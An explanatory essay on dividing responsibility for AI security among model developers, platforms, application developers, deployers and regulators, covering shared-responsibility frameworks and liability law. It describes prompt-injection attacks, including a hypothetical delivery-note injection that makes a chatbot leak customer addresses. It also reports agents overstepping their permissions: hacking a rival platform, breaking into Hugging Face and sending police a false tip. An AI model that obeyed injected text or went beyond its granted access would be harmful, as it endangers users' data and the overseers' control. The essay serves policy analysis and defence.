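# Who is responsible for AI security: developers, businesses and regulators, and the pressure to put speed first

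## What AI security protects and who takes part in it

AI security means protecting AI systems, their data and the systems they can access against attack, theft, misuse and unauthorised action. One company trains a model, other businesses build and deploy products that use it, and public authorities set and enforce rules. Each can prevent some failures but not others, so it is unclear who is responsible for AI security, and by 2026 companies, courts and legislatures were arguing about it.

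The network equipment maker Cisco, which sells AI security products, says in its *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) that researchers, policymakers and practitioners define "AI security" and "AI safety" inconsistently. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, separate the two by intent. They define safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as withstanding deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message, which noise on the line may garble. A checksum, a short number that Alice computes from the message and Bob computes again, will catch that. An attacker, Eve, can defeat the checksum by altering the message and computing a new one to match. Alice therefore needs a code that depends on a secret key to detect Eve's changes, even if they damage the message in the same way as noise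 would.

The split by intent suits a chatbot that only talks, but it suits an AI agent less well, because an agent also takes actions, such as running code or sending messages. An agent that acts without permission is both a safety and a security problem. If an agent deletes customer records that nobody asked it to delete, the definition by intent makes this a safety failure because there was no attacker, but protecting records from loss is also ordinary security work. NIST, the US standards agency, takes this wider view. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers hostile inputs and sabotaged models, but also models that threaten security by pursuing the wrong objective even though nobody has tampered with them. Researchers at Princeton replied in *RFC AI Agent Security* that an agent can threaten security even without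 a wrong objective, because the same agent given the same task under identical conditions frequently produces different outcomes. NCSC-NZ's *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which cyber agencies from five countries wrote together, also treats an agent's own behaviour as a risk alongside attacks on it.

### Four kinds of failure

AI security protects a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, because anyone who copies them has the model. An intruder with an employee's password might copy the file and run the model on other machines, where the developer can neither monitor its use nor cut off access. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that the release of weights is irreversible and that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. They are writing about weights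 that developers publish on purpose, but a thief can remove the safeguards in the same way.

**Tampered training data.** In data poisoning, an attacker adds malicious material to a model's training data. Someone could fill a public forum with posts praising malicious software, so that a model trained on the forum later recommends it. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to record where public training data came from, which at least lets them check whether a reported attack reached their model.

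In a **prompt injection** attack, the attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, so that the system will follow them. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is processing as one stream of text, and does not reliably tell them apart. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which security researchers showed that the browser agent Perplexity Comet could treat the content of a malicious web page as commands. Developers have made such attacks harder but have not eliminated them.

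An AI agent can exceed its permissions. For example, an agent told to remove duplicate invoices might find that it lacks the right to delete files, come across an administrator's password in a shared note, and use it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 newspaper report of an OpenAI agent that hacked a rival platform by itself. An agent can also go beyond its instructions while staying within its technical permissions, because somebody gave it far more access than the job needed. The standard precaution against this is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task requires.

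### One chatbot and the parties behind it

An online shop, for example, might have a support chatbot. When a customer asks about a parcel, the chatbot looks up the order in the shop's customer database and replies. A *model developer* trained the language model behind the chatbot, and a *cloud platform* runs the model on its computers. An *application developer*, in this case a small software firm, built the chatbot on top of the model. The firm wrote the system prompt (standing instructions that set the chatbot's role and rules) and the code through which the model queries the database. The shop is the *deployer*, the business that puts the system to use, and the customer is the *user*.

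| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, test results, known weaknesses of the model | The weights, and the behaviour that training instils |
| Cloud platform | Computing activity; conversations only as far as its terms and the customer's settings allow | Where the model runs, and how far it is isolated from other systems |
| Application developer | Its own code and prompt, and the model's behaviour in its tests | The prompt, the tools the model can call, the checks before each call |
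| Deployer (the shop) | Conversations, complaints, the contents of the database | The chatbot's access to the database, which actions need staff approval, whether the chatbot stays on |
| User | The replies | What they type |

These names are not standard. ETSI calls the shop a "System Operator". Reed and colleagues call the software firm the "deployer" and the shop the "user". Under the EU's AI Act, the shop is the "deployer" and whoever develops the system is its "provider".

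A model's developer may see little of how its model is used. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs other companies' models on a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, AWS copies each model into accounts that the model's developer cannot enter, so the developer sees no logs, prompts or replies. If somebody tricked the shop's chatbot week after week, the model's developer might never know. This is a commercial arrangement, and it has exceptions. AWS's *Data retention* page describes a setting that lets AWS keep conversations and share them with the developer, and customers must accept it to use certain models.

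Application developers, in turn, may have little insight into the design decisions behind the models they rely on, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on company practice. Staufer and colleagues found the same pattern in HubSpot Breeze, a tool businesses use to configure their own agents. HubSpot cannot anticipate every way customers will use the tool, and customers cannot inspect the underlying model.

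Suppose an attacker places an order and uses the delivery notes box to tell the chatbot to list the last hundred customers' addresses. The chatbot reads the note when it looks up the order and follows the instruction. The model developer could have trained the model to resist such tricks better, the software firm could have restricted every query to the logged-in customer, and the shop could have given the chatbot a database account that shows only parcel status. Economists of law would look for the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent a given harm at the lowest cost. The hundred customers could not have prevented the leak. They may never have opened the chat window, and Reed and colleagues use a separate word, "recipient", for people who experience an AI system's action without having helped produce it.

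A regulator can set duties, inspect, and punish those who fall short, but it cannot retrain the model, rewrite the prompt or close the database itself. The EU's AI Act gives duties to several participants and, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains, treats a business that substantially modifies a high-risk system as that system's provider. Reed and colleagues argue that much existing regulation assumes the regulated business knows the risks of its activity and can control them. But when a financial regulator questions a bank about its chatbot, the bank may not know the answer, and the model developer who does may be outside the regulator's authority.

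### Three meanings of "responsible"

"The shop is responsible for the chatbot's security" can mean that the shop has the *task* of securing it. It can also mean *accountability*, where the shop has to answer for the task and show that it was done, or *liability*, the legal duty to pay for harm or face another legal penalty. People switch between these meanings without noticing, so in much of the argument about AI security they are talking about different things.

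In the delivery-note attack, the three could fall to different parties. The shop's contract may give the software firm the task of restricting database queries. The shop still answers to its customers and to the data protection authority, because it collected the addresses. The money could come from the shop, an insurer, or the software firm if the contract lets the shop reclaim its losses. If nobody pays, the customers bear the loss. Economists call that an *externality*, a cost of one party's decision that falls on others.

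Under *negligence*, a party is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a software firm that followed good practice may owe nothing. *Strict liability* requires a party to pay for the harm it caused, however careful it was. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to the makers of defective components and software.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page makes customers responsible for what they and their end users put into the service and for what comes out, though AWS may run its own automated checks for abuse. This division of duties between platform and customer is common in the cloud industry.

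Even a single security task can be the responsibility of several parties. To apply least privilege, Casper and colleagues ask agent developers to limit permissions to the task at hand, deployers to decide which actions need fresh approval, and cloud platforms to supply isolated environments. ETSI requires both developers and system operators to ensure that an AI system gets only the permissions it needs. Giving two parties the same duty may be safer than giving it to one, provided that neither assumes the other has carried it out.

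### Why the chain is hard to divide

"Chain" is a simplification. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) describe a network with loops in which, for example, data from users flows back to improve the model. Starting from 36 model developers, they used software to collect more than 13,000 public documents, dating from November 2022 to October 2026, and to extract the business relationships in them. The resulting map links about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 without those that appear only rarely. Coverage is densest around the large developers and private deals are missing, so small firms like the one behind the shop's chatbot are likely to be left out.

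A company can also hold several roles at once. Cen and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, supplies models and operates its own chatbot. If the shop had bought a finished chatbot from a model developer, one company would fill two rows of the table and have a much fuller view of the system. Staufer and colleagues use OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent to show that a company that controls everything from model to product can coordinate its safeguards, which most firms that build on someone else's model cannot do. Roles can also change. A shop that trains the model further on its own support transcripts becomes a developer of sorts, as the US government agency NTIA recognised early on in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024). Duties therefore have to depend on what a company does with a system, because its usual label in the industry may be misleading.

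Nearly all of the 30 prominent AI agents that Staufer and colleagues examined relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. This dependence on a few suppliers means that one weakness can affect many products, but also that evaluators have fewer models to study. Testing the model alone is not enough, because the danger depends on which tools an agent has and how freely it can use them. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 30. These figures cover information that was public by the end of 2025, so they show what an outsider such as a deployer could find out. Companies may well have tested more than they published.

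Reed and colleagues conclude that no single actor has a complete picture of the system. They give three reasons why the business at the end of the chain does not learn of a risk: a supplier may keep it confidential, a supplier may not know that it has created the risk, or the risk may arise only when separately built parts interact. Microsoft funds their research project, but their proposals would bring suppliers like Microsoft further under regulation.

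Disclosure helps with confidentiality. ETSI requires developers to tell system operators about threats that the developers cannot resolve. NTIA wanted developers and deployers to share information with each other, with deployers reporting the actual effects. But suppliers cannot disclose risks they have not noticed. When a problem comes from the combination of model, prompt and database, someone has to test the assembled system. In the shop's case, that is probably the shop or its software firm.

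Reed and colleagues infer from this that giving one party every duty would make it liable for things it could neither know nor control, although they would still hold the regulated business primarily responsible. That seems right but incomplete, because each party chooses some of its ignorance. For example, a shop that never asks for test results has decided not to look, and so has a developer that declines usage data it could obtain.

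## The view that each party answers for the layer it controls

Cloud companies and many AI vendors hold that whoever controls a part of an AI system should secure that part. In the online shop's case, the model developer is responsible for the model, the cloud platform for the computers, the software firm for its code and prompt, and the shop for its data and for what it allows the chatbot to do. The argument is mostly practical, since only the party that controls a component can repair it. Supporters also expect the rule to save time after an attack, when the parties would otherwise argue about who should act.

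### Where the rule comes from

The rule comes from cloud computing, in which businesses rent computers and software from a provider. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS handles security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides one physical machine among many customers. Customers handle security "in" the cloud, which covers whatever they put there. If a clinic stores patient records on AWS and sets the folder to public by mistake, the clinic answers for the resulting leak, even though the records were on AWS's machines, because AWS's part worked as intended.

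How much the customer has to do depends on what it rents. With *infrastructure as a service* (IaaS), it rents a bare virtual computer and must install the operating system's security updates, configure the firewall and look after its own applications. With *platform as a service* (PaaS), the provider also runs the operating system, but the customer is still responsible for its applications and data, as Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* explains. With *software as a service* (SaaS), such as web-based email, the provider runs the application too. In all three cases, Microsoft lists data, devices, accounts and control over who has access as the customer's responsibility.

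"Shared" has a narrow meaning here. AWS gives the example of security updates, which both sides must install. AWS updates its infrastructure, and the customer updates its own operating system and applications, without either checking the other's work.

Microsoft says the arrangement improves security, because organisations that run their own data centres often lack the money and staff to cover everything, and attackers exploit the gaps. But customers have to know which duties they kept. Early cloud customers often did not, according to the analysts Dave Vellante and Krista Case in SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026). Many believed that AWS or the software vendor would safeguard their data in the cloud, and AWS had to teach them otherwise. VerSprite, a security consultancy, says in *The AI Security Letter* that businesses moved to the cloud without anyone properly enforcing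 shared-responsibility models.

Responsibility is harder to divide by layer when one of the layers is a language model. A computer either has a security update or lacks it, whereas a model resists hidden instructions only some of the time. The model also reads the shop's records together with its instructions, so a careless decision about the database can make the model behave badly.

### Five layers and one accountable party

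The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group under the standards body OASIS, has tried to revise how responsibility for AI is divided. Its governing board approved the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* on 26 May 2026. The framework has five layers, where earlier schemes had three, mainly because CoSAI wanted one for industry-specific rules and another for the supply of models.

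| Layer | What it covers | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Business and Usage | Industry regulation, usage policy, staff training | Deployer |
| AI Information | Training data, the data a system may reach, staff use of unapproved AI tools | Deployer and model developer |
| AI Application | The product, its safeguards and its connections to other systems | Application developer and agent platform provider |
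| AI Platform | The computers and services that run the model | Cloud platform and model developer |
| AI Model Provider | Training, testing, documentation, disclosure of weaknesses | Model developer |

CoSAI assigns eight roles to these layers. Four roughly match the parties behind the shop's chatbot: model provider (its name for the model developer), platform provider, application developer and user. The other four are data suppliers, companies that serve a model's answers to customers, companies that supply the software for running agents, and the people who govern AI inside an organisation. One company can hold several roles.

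CoSAI's central rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. CoSAI uses "responsible" for the party assigned the task, and several companies may work on the same safeguard as long as only one is accountable for it. The rule also allows a second safeguard to back up the first.

Three of the five layers in the table have two accountable parties. That need not break the rule of one accountable party, since a layer contains many components and each could still have one owner. The rule is harder to apply to agents. CoSAI grades them from L0, which only provide information, to L5, which take decisions across several areas of a business while people review them afterwards. At L0 and L1, the user or the deployer answers for what the agent does, because a person starts every action. At L2 and L3, the application developer does. At L4 and L5, the agent platform provider "assumes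 shared accountability" with the application developer, so the rule does not hold for the most autonomous agents. CoSAI could reply that the two companies should split the agent's behaviour into smaller components. But it is not obvious what those would be, since the planning software, the prompt and the model may all contribute to a bad decision.

The framework also departs in places from the idea that duties follow control. For content filtering, CoSAI makes the deployer responsible for doing the work and the model developer accountable for it. On a service like Amazon's Bedrock, the developer normally sees no prompts or replies, so it would be accountable for filtering it could not inspect.

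### The leaking chatbot, divided four ways

In CoSAI's worked example, which closely resembles the delivery-note attack on the shop, a prompt injection gets past the safeguards of a customer-facing chatbot and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model developer answers for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud platform answers for isolating its customers' systems from one another, which limits how far the damage can spread. The application developer answers for checking inputs and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deployer answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach and preparing for incidents.

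According to CoSAI (2026), the model provider usually blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the limits of the model. Under the framework, the question is instead "which layer's controls failed, and who owns remediation for each?"

This makes repairs easier, because all four companies can start work the same afternoon, each on something it controls. CoSAI is less helpful in assigning blame, since it mostly lists each party's duties. But it does say that the application developer's duty should have prevented the exposure, and it says this of no other party's. In the shop's case, that points to the small software firm.

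But the shop had a duty to decide what the chatbot could access. If it never set a limit and the software firm never asked for one, the firm can say it had no rule to enforce, and the shop can say it relied on the firm's expertise. The framework sets out what both should have done, which is useful before the attack, but it doesn't cover how to divide the cost afterwards.

CoSAI also divides the text that reaches a model. "Customer" here means the business that buys the cloud service, not a shopper at the keyboard.

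| Text | IaaS | PaaS | SaaS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user types | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| System prompt | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
| Instructions for using tools | Customer | Agent platform provider | Application developer |
| Built-in safety instructions | Model developer | Model developer | Model developer |

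The delivery note could count as user input, because the attacker typed it, but it is closer to a retrieved document, because the chatbot read it while looking up an order. If the software firm built the chatbot on a managed platform, the table's entry for retrieved documents is "Shared", the only such entry in the table. Hidden instructions in retrieved text are a main route for prompt injection, so it would help if the table named a single responsible party there.

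### When every layer did its job

In CoSAI's example, somebody failed to meet their duties, but a harder case is one in which everybody meets them and the data still leaks. Suppose the shop also has an assistant for its staff. It can read every order because staff answer questions about all of them, and it can send email because staff write to couriers. A stranger sends the shop a message with a hidden instruction to email the customer list to an outside address.

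Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model follows one such instruction in 100, a figure its developer has published. The software firm's filter misses one in 20, which is good for such a filter. If the two fail independently, one message in 2,000 gets through, and an attacker who sends 10,000 messages can expect about five successes. The attacker can expect more if wordings that work on the model also tend to get past the filter. The developer documented the weakness, the firm built and tested a filter, the cloud platform isolated the system, and the shop had a good reason for each permission. The danger came from combining access to all orders, exposure to strangers' messages and the ability to send email.

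The shop and its suppliers probably should have listed this combination as a component and given it an owner, as a defender of the layered view could argue, but somebody has to notice the combination before anyone can list it. Reed and colleagues warned of risks like this, which arise only when separately built parts interact, and a chart of the parts will not necessarily show them.

CoSAI's closest answer is a governance role inside the deploying organisation. The people in it assign accountability across all the layers, review incidents and fix recurring problems. CoSAI's implementation plan also includes incident rehearsals and tests of coordination with vendors in the third month of a 90-day phase. It calls for a committee with an executive sponsor and a lead for each of the five layers. A bank can fill those six positions, but the online shop may not have enough people to do so.

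Responsibilities that no layer covers tend to fall to the deployer, even though the deployer may understand the model least. CoSAI never states this as a principle, but it follows from CoSAI giving the deployer the only role that involves looking at the whole system.

The question of who leads the response is also partly open. CoSAI makes the deployer accountable for having procedures, and it supplies sample prompts that an organisation can give a language model to work out the remaining responsibilities. One of these prompts describes the same chatbot leak and is used to identify who is responsible for detection, containment and cleanup. Each organisation will have to settle that for itself, preferably in its contracts and before an attack.

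### Microsoft's version

Microsoft's scheme for AI has three layers. The platform layer runs the model, the application layer is the product built around it, and the usage layer is what people do with the product. Microsoft writes that security duties "generally reside with whoever performs the tasks", although the provider may let customers adjust some controls. As in the older cloud model, the division of responsibility depends on the product. For finished software such as its Copilot assistants, Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the whole application, including the model, the plugins and the safety systems. On Azure AI, where customers build their own applications, it shares responsibility with them for designing, tuning and integrating models.

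Microsoft and CoSAI divide responsibility for prompt injection differently. Microsoft commits to securing the infrastructure, the hosting of models and "platform-level safeguards". It holds customers accountable for how they apply AI, including "mitigating prompt injection risks". CoSAI also gives the application developer most of the practical defences, but it holds the model developer responsible for the model's susceptibility. Microsoft's wording omits that responsibility. It also makes no exception for Copilot customers, who can change neither the model nor Microsoft's safety systems. The practical difference may be smaller than the wording suggests, because Microsoft refers customers to a more detailed AI page and builds filters for harmful inputs into its services. Still, if a vendor treats a weakness as outside the scope of what it will fix, a customer who has accepted this wording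 will find it hard to object.

Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished products like Copilot, because these require the least expertise and leave them with the fewest duties. It recommends custom models only for organisations with deep expertise in data science and security. Following this advice means buying more from Microsoft, but it is sensible for a small business, which is unlikely to defend a chatbot better than a large vendor can. According to CoSAI, the drawbacks of finished AI software are limited insight into the model's behaviour, dependence on the provider's safety systems, and difficulty switching vendors. The business hands over most of the security work, but the data still belongs to its customers, who will still complain to the business.

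According to CoSAI, Amazon had not published an AI version of its shared responsibility model when CoSAI finished its framework. Amazon does offer the AWS *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which sorts agents by how autonomously they can act and helps customers secure each kind. The matrix overlaps with CoSAI's levels of autonomy.

### Voluntary schemes, mostly from vendors

No one is required to follow these frameworks and matrices. OASIS published CoSAI's framework as a "Non-Standards Track" document, so it is not even a formal voluntary standard. A vendor's matrix binds a customer only to the extent that their contract adopts it, and the vendor usually writes that contract.

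Vendors also did much of the drafting. CoSAI's list of contributors and reviewers includes staff of Cisco, Intel, Meta, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and Dell, and the co-chairs of its technical steering committee work for Anthropic and IBM. None of the three main authors names a large vendor as their employer, and several other people give only a personal address. Nobody on the list gives an address at a hospital, a bank or a regulator. CoSAI counts faster sales and lower support costs among the benefits for vendors.

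Parts of CoSAI's framework plainly do not favour its authors' employers over their customers. CoSAI gives model developers duties that Microsoft's wording leaves out, and it wants them to hand over test results and documentation of their training data. If the framework does favour those employers, it does so by leaving open who bears the cost of a failure that no single layer caused and what happens to a company that ignores its duties.

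The scheme gives regulators almost no part. None of its eight roles is a regulator, though CoSAI notes that the governance role can correspond to a public authority where it includes enforcing the law. Regulatory requirements apply first to the deployer, which must meet them and pass them down to its suppliers. This suits a hospital that has to satisfy a medical regulator, but it is less useful when a model developer's carelessness affects thousands of deployers, because each would have to press the developer separately.

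CoSAI's framework sets out who is accountable and what evidence would show it, but leaves penalties, liability and repair to regulation, contracts and company policy. CoSAI advises organisations to write the consequences of failure into their contracts at each boundary between layers. It describes its work as a complement to existing standards and to the EU's AI Act, which sets legal duties by level of risk.

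The reply is partly right. A court deciding whether a software firm took reasonable care could use a document that sets out what such firms ought to do. Contracts are a weaker support, because a small shop cannot negotiate terms with a large model developer, and the hundred customers whose addresses leaked have no contract with most of the companies involved. CoSAI also promises more than a map of responsibilities when it says that the framework is "designed to end that cycle" of finger-pointing. Companies point fingers because failures lose them money and damage their reputations, and they will probably continue until something outside the framework determines who bears the losses.

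In one of CoSAI's own examples, Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. CoSAI concludes that nobody at the airline was clearly responsible for deciding what the chatbot could promise. That may be true, but the passenger got his money without anyone having to trace the fault to a layer.

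Vellante and Case argue that dividing the technology into layers is not enough for agents, and that a model of accountability must also establish who can do what, who can stop an action, who can prove what happened and who pays. CoSAI addresses the first three. It sets out permissions, requires that people can intervene immediately in any autonomous agent, and asks for logs of the agent's actions. In its example of an intervention plan, an "incident commander" can halt an agent within seconds of a safety violation. CoSAI chose not to address who pays.

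### The letter of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, AWS and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). OpenAI led the effort. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* reported nearly 130 signatories, and TechInformed later counted more than 150.

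OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* rests on three principles: present security will not be enough, more defenders need AI that is good at security work, and the response has to be collective. The signatories address four groups. Every organisation should treat cyber defence as urgently as an incident already under way and fix its most dangerous weaknesses first. Security companies should test defences continuously and help critical infrastructure operators, such as hospitals and water utilities, install AI tools. Governments should coordinate the response, fund services that cannot afford it, widen access to defensive AI and impose consequences on attackers. Frontier AI companies should provide access to their models, "significant funding", training and practical help, and make the identities of AI agents traceable.

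Peterson, writing for Sophos, a security company that signed the letter, calls cyber defence "a shared responsibility". The phrase has nearly the opposite meaning in cloud computing, where AWS uses it to mark where its own duties stop. In the letter, security companies, governments and AI companies all have the same duty to arrange hands-on support for critical infrastructure, and both governments and AI companies should provide money. The letter contains no amounts or deadlines and names nobody to coordinate the work, so a water utility that needed help could not learn from it whom to call. Anthropic, Cisco and IBM, whose staff worked on CoSAI's rule of one accountable party, also signed.

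James Lyne, chief executive of the security training organisation SANS, made this criticism soon afterwards. He welcomed much of the letter but thought it contained too little about methods and who would carry them out, according to Martin (2026), in *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security*. Lyne has an interest in making this point because SANS trains the people who would do the work, but the letter's text supports him. Advisers at the security research firm IANS said in *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) that the challenge was to turn AI capabilities into operational readiness, which requires trained staff, cooperation between government and business, and stronger basic security.

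It would be unfair to expect a detailed plan from an open letter, and Martin's complaint is about who is calling for action. He accepts that many leaders of AI companies are acting in good faith. But he sees some merit in the charge that these companies advance their products quickly, cause serious problems, and then write letters asking governments and the security industry to deal with the consequences. The signatories did give AI companies a list of tasks, but it includes neither slower releases nor payment for damage that the companies' own agents cause. Martin wants the signatories' next letter to set out a realistic framework of legal accountability for what AI agents do in cyberspace.

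## The view that model developers should carry most of the responsibility

Some legislators, lawyers and security specialists want the companies that train AI models to be held responsible for most of the harm those models cause. They argue that responsibility should start with the developer, and that an online shop that uses a chatbot and the shop's software firm should pay only in exceptional cases. They can still accept that the shop should limit what its chatbot can access.

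Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reaches a version of this view by distinguishing malicious hackers with better tools from AI agents that escape their developers' control. He finds very little evidence that hackers have used AI to damaging effect so far, and he credits the leading companies with releasing their strongest models carefully. Nobody can stop a hostile state from wanting to attack, but an agent can act only because people have let it. Martin argues that it would be absurd if the public had more to fear from the products of lawful companies than from criminals, though he is cautious about concluding that it already does.

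This is why he wants frontier companies to propose a workable framework of legal accountability for what their agents do. The obvious weakness is that the companies would be drafting the rules by which others judge them. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri who has sponsored two liability proposals, flatly rejects letting the companies write regulations. The two men's positions may be closer than they sound. Developers know which logs exist and how quickly somebody could halt an agent, and a legislature needs that information from them, but not their view on who should pay.

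### Four premises

The argument for holding developers mostly responsible is that they create the hazard, know the most about it, can fix it once for every customer, and profit from releasing the model.

A model's skill at breaking into computers comes from its training, and most customers who rent the model neither asked for that skill nor can remove it. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos described a model that guided an attacker into a water facility's control network and attempted more than 2,800 attacks on its login credentials, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). The model supplied the ability to carry out the attacker's aim. The developer contributed less to the shop's address leak. Looking up addresses is useful in a support chatbot, and it became dangerous because somebody connected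 the chatbot to every customer's record. But the model was also vulnerable to hidden instructions, so the developer created part of that hazard too.

Developers know most about the model, but often little about the system a customer has built around it. That is a better argument for a duty to test and warn than for a duty to pay for every failure. A defender could answer that liability would make developers learn more about these systems. A developer that had to pay for leaks would probably ask its customers how they had set up their chatbots, and might refuse to serve those who wouldn't say.

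The premise about fixing is probably the strongest. If the developer halved the rate at which the model in the shop's staff assistant follows hidden instructions, the attacker's expected successes would fall from about five to two or three. Every other business using the updated model would get the same improvement without doing anything, whereas a better filter at one software firm protects only that firm's clients. Since so many agents depend on the same few models, a few companies could improve much of the market. But those companies cannot reduce the shop's database permissions or update weights that somebody has already downloaded.

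The argument from profit is partly moral, since it holds that whoever gains from taking a risk should not leave strangers to bear the losses. This applies to developers, but also to a shop that uses a chatbot to save on support staff. A developer that had to pay damages would also raise its prices, so customers such as the shop would pay part of the damages. Supporters can accept this, because the shop would then see the full cost of its chatbot, including the expected damage. The argument applies less to a university that gives a model away.

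The incidents of 2026 did much to make this view popular, but they support less of it than they seem to. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) recounts how an internal Anthropic agent tried to fill in US visa applications and sent police a false tip about a murder. In both cases the developer was running the agent itself. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *AI and Liability* (2026) that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, much as a company answers for a human agent who signs contracts in its name. That rule would also make OpenAI responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. These cases therefore don't show who should pay when a hospital deploys somebody else's model and it misbehaves.

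### What a panel of 272 experts thought

Expert opinion also points to developers, though not to them alone. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 international AI experts in late 2025 by the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their ratings. Across 24 kinds of AI risk, rated over three rounds, the panel assigned the highest responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies. It judged users and the general public the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues conclude that incentives are misaligned, because the parties who should act are not the ones who would suffer most.

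The panel also doubted that developers would act well if left alone. It rated competition between AI developers or states as one of the most severe risks, level with dangerous AI capabilities at 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5. It estimated a 16.6% chance that such competition would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage.

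These ratings give only limited support to developer liability. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility by who is able to address a risk, who ought to, and whose inaction would let the harm happen, none of which implies a duty to pay. An expert could give developers the highest rating and still think that a hospital should compensate its own patients. The panel also placed public authorities alongside developers, so advocates of regulation can cite the result equally well. The panel answered before the rogue-agent incidents of summer 2026, which might have changed some ratings. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. As a large bank, it probably deploys other companies' models and so has some interest in the answer, though Saeri and colleagues report that it did not influence the analysis.

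### How strict liability would work

Many advocates of developer responsibility want strict liability. Kahn's example is the owner of a tiger, who in many places must compensate anyone the animal hurts, whatever precautions the owner took.

Negligence puts pressure on how carefully a developer releases a model. Strict liability could increase that pressure and also affect whether the developer releases the model at all. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard costs $2 million a year and prevents $5 million a year of harm to other people. No competitor uses it, and a court would consider the developer reasonably careful without it. Under negligence, the developer can skip the safeguard and leave the harm to its victims. Under strict liability, it would owe the $5 million if it skipped the safeguard, so it would buy it. Now suppose that another $1 million of harm would occur each year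 whatever the developer did. Under strict liability, it would owe that too, so a product that earned less than $3 million a year before paying for the safeguard and the remaining harm would not be worth releasing.

Strict liability would also spare victims from having to prove negligence. That is hard to do because they must show what a careful developer would have done during training, and most of the evidence is in the developer's files. They would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. This is fairly easy if an agent breaks into a company by itself, but harder with the shop's chatbot, where a stranger typed the instruction and several companies' decisions let it succeed.

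Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' business. It may fail because the cause of a loss can be hard to establish, and because no company can pay more than it owns. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a developer, the developer would lose no more if it were ten times larger. Damages are therefore likely to work best for frequent, medium-sized losses with a clear cause, and worst for the catastrophes that many supporters have in mind. Compulsory insurance could help with a moderate disaster, but probably not with an attack that cut off a region's power for a month.

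Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, proposed a narrower version at the September hearing. According to LaCasse, he would hold both developers and deployers strictly liable when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death. He also wanted consumers to be able to sue both under federal hacking law. His strict liability rule would not cover the shop's leak, since a leaked address injures nobody physically.

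### The AI LEAD Act

The most detailed proposal before Congress, the AI LEAD Act, predates the incidents. Hawley and Dick Durbin, a Democratic senator from Illinois, introduced it in September 2025, mainly with chatbots that had harmed teenagers in mind. The bill would classify AI systems as products. In his office's announcement, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley asks why parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car but not the maker of a harmful AI system. The sponsors also hoped to discourage companies from rushing products to market.

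The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) gives a claimant four ways to win against a developer:

| Claim | What the claimant must prove, besides harm | Can the developer escape by showing care? |
|---|---|---|
| Careless design | Lack of reasonable care and, usually, that a reasonable alternative design existed | Yes |
| Failure to warn | Inadequate warnings about a risk that the developer knew of or should have foreseen | Yes |
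| Broken promise | A specific promise about the product that the product did not meet | No |
| Dangerous defect | A defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse | No |

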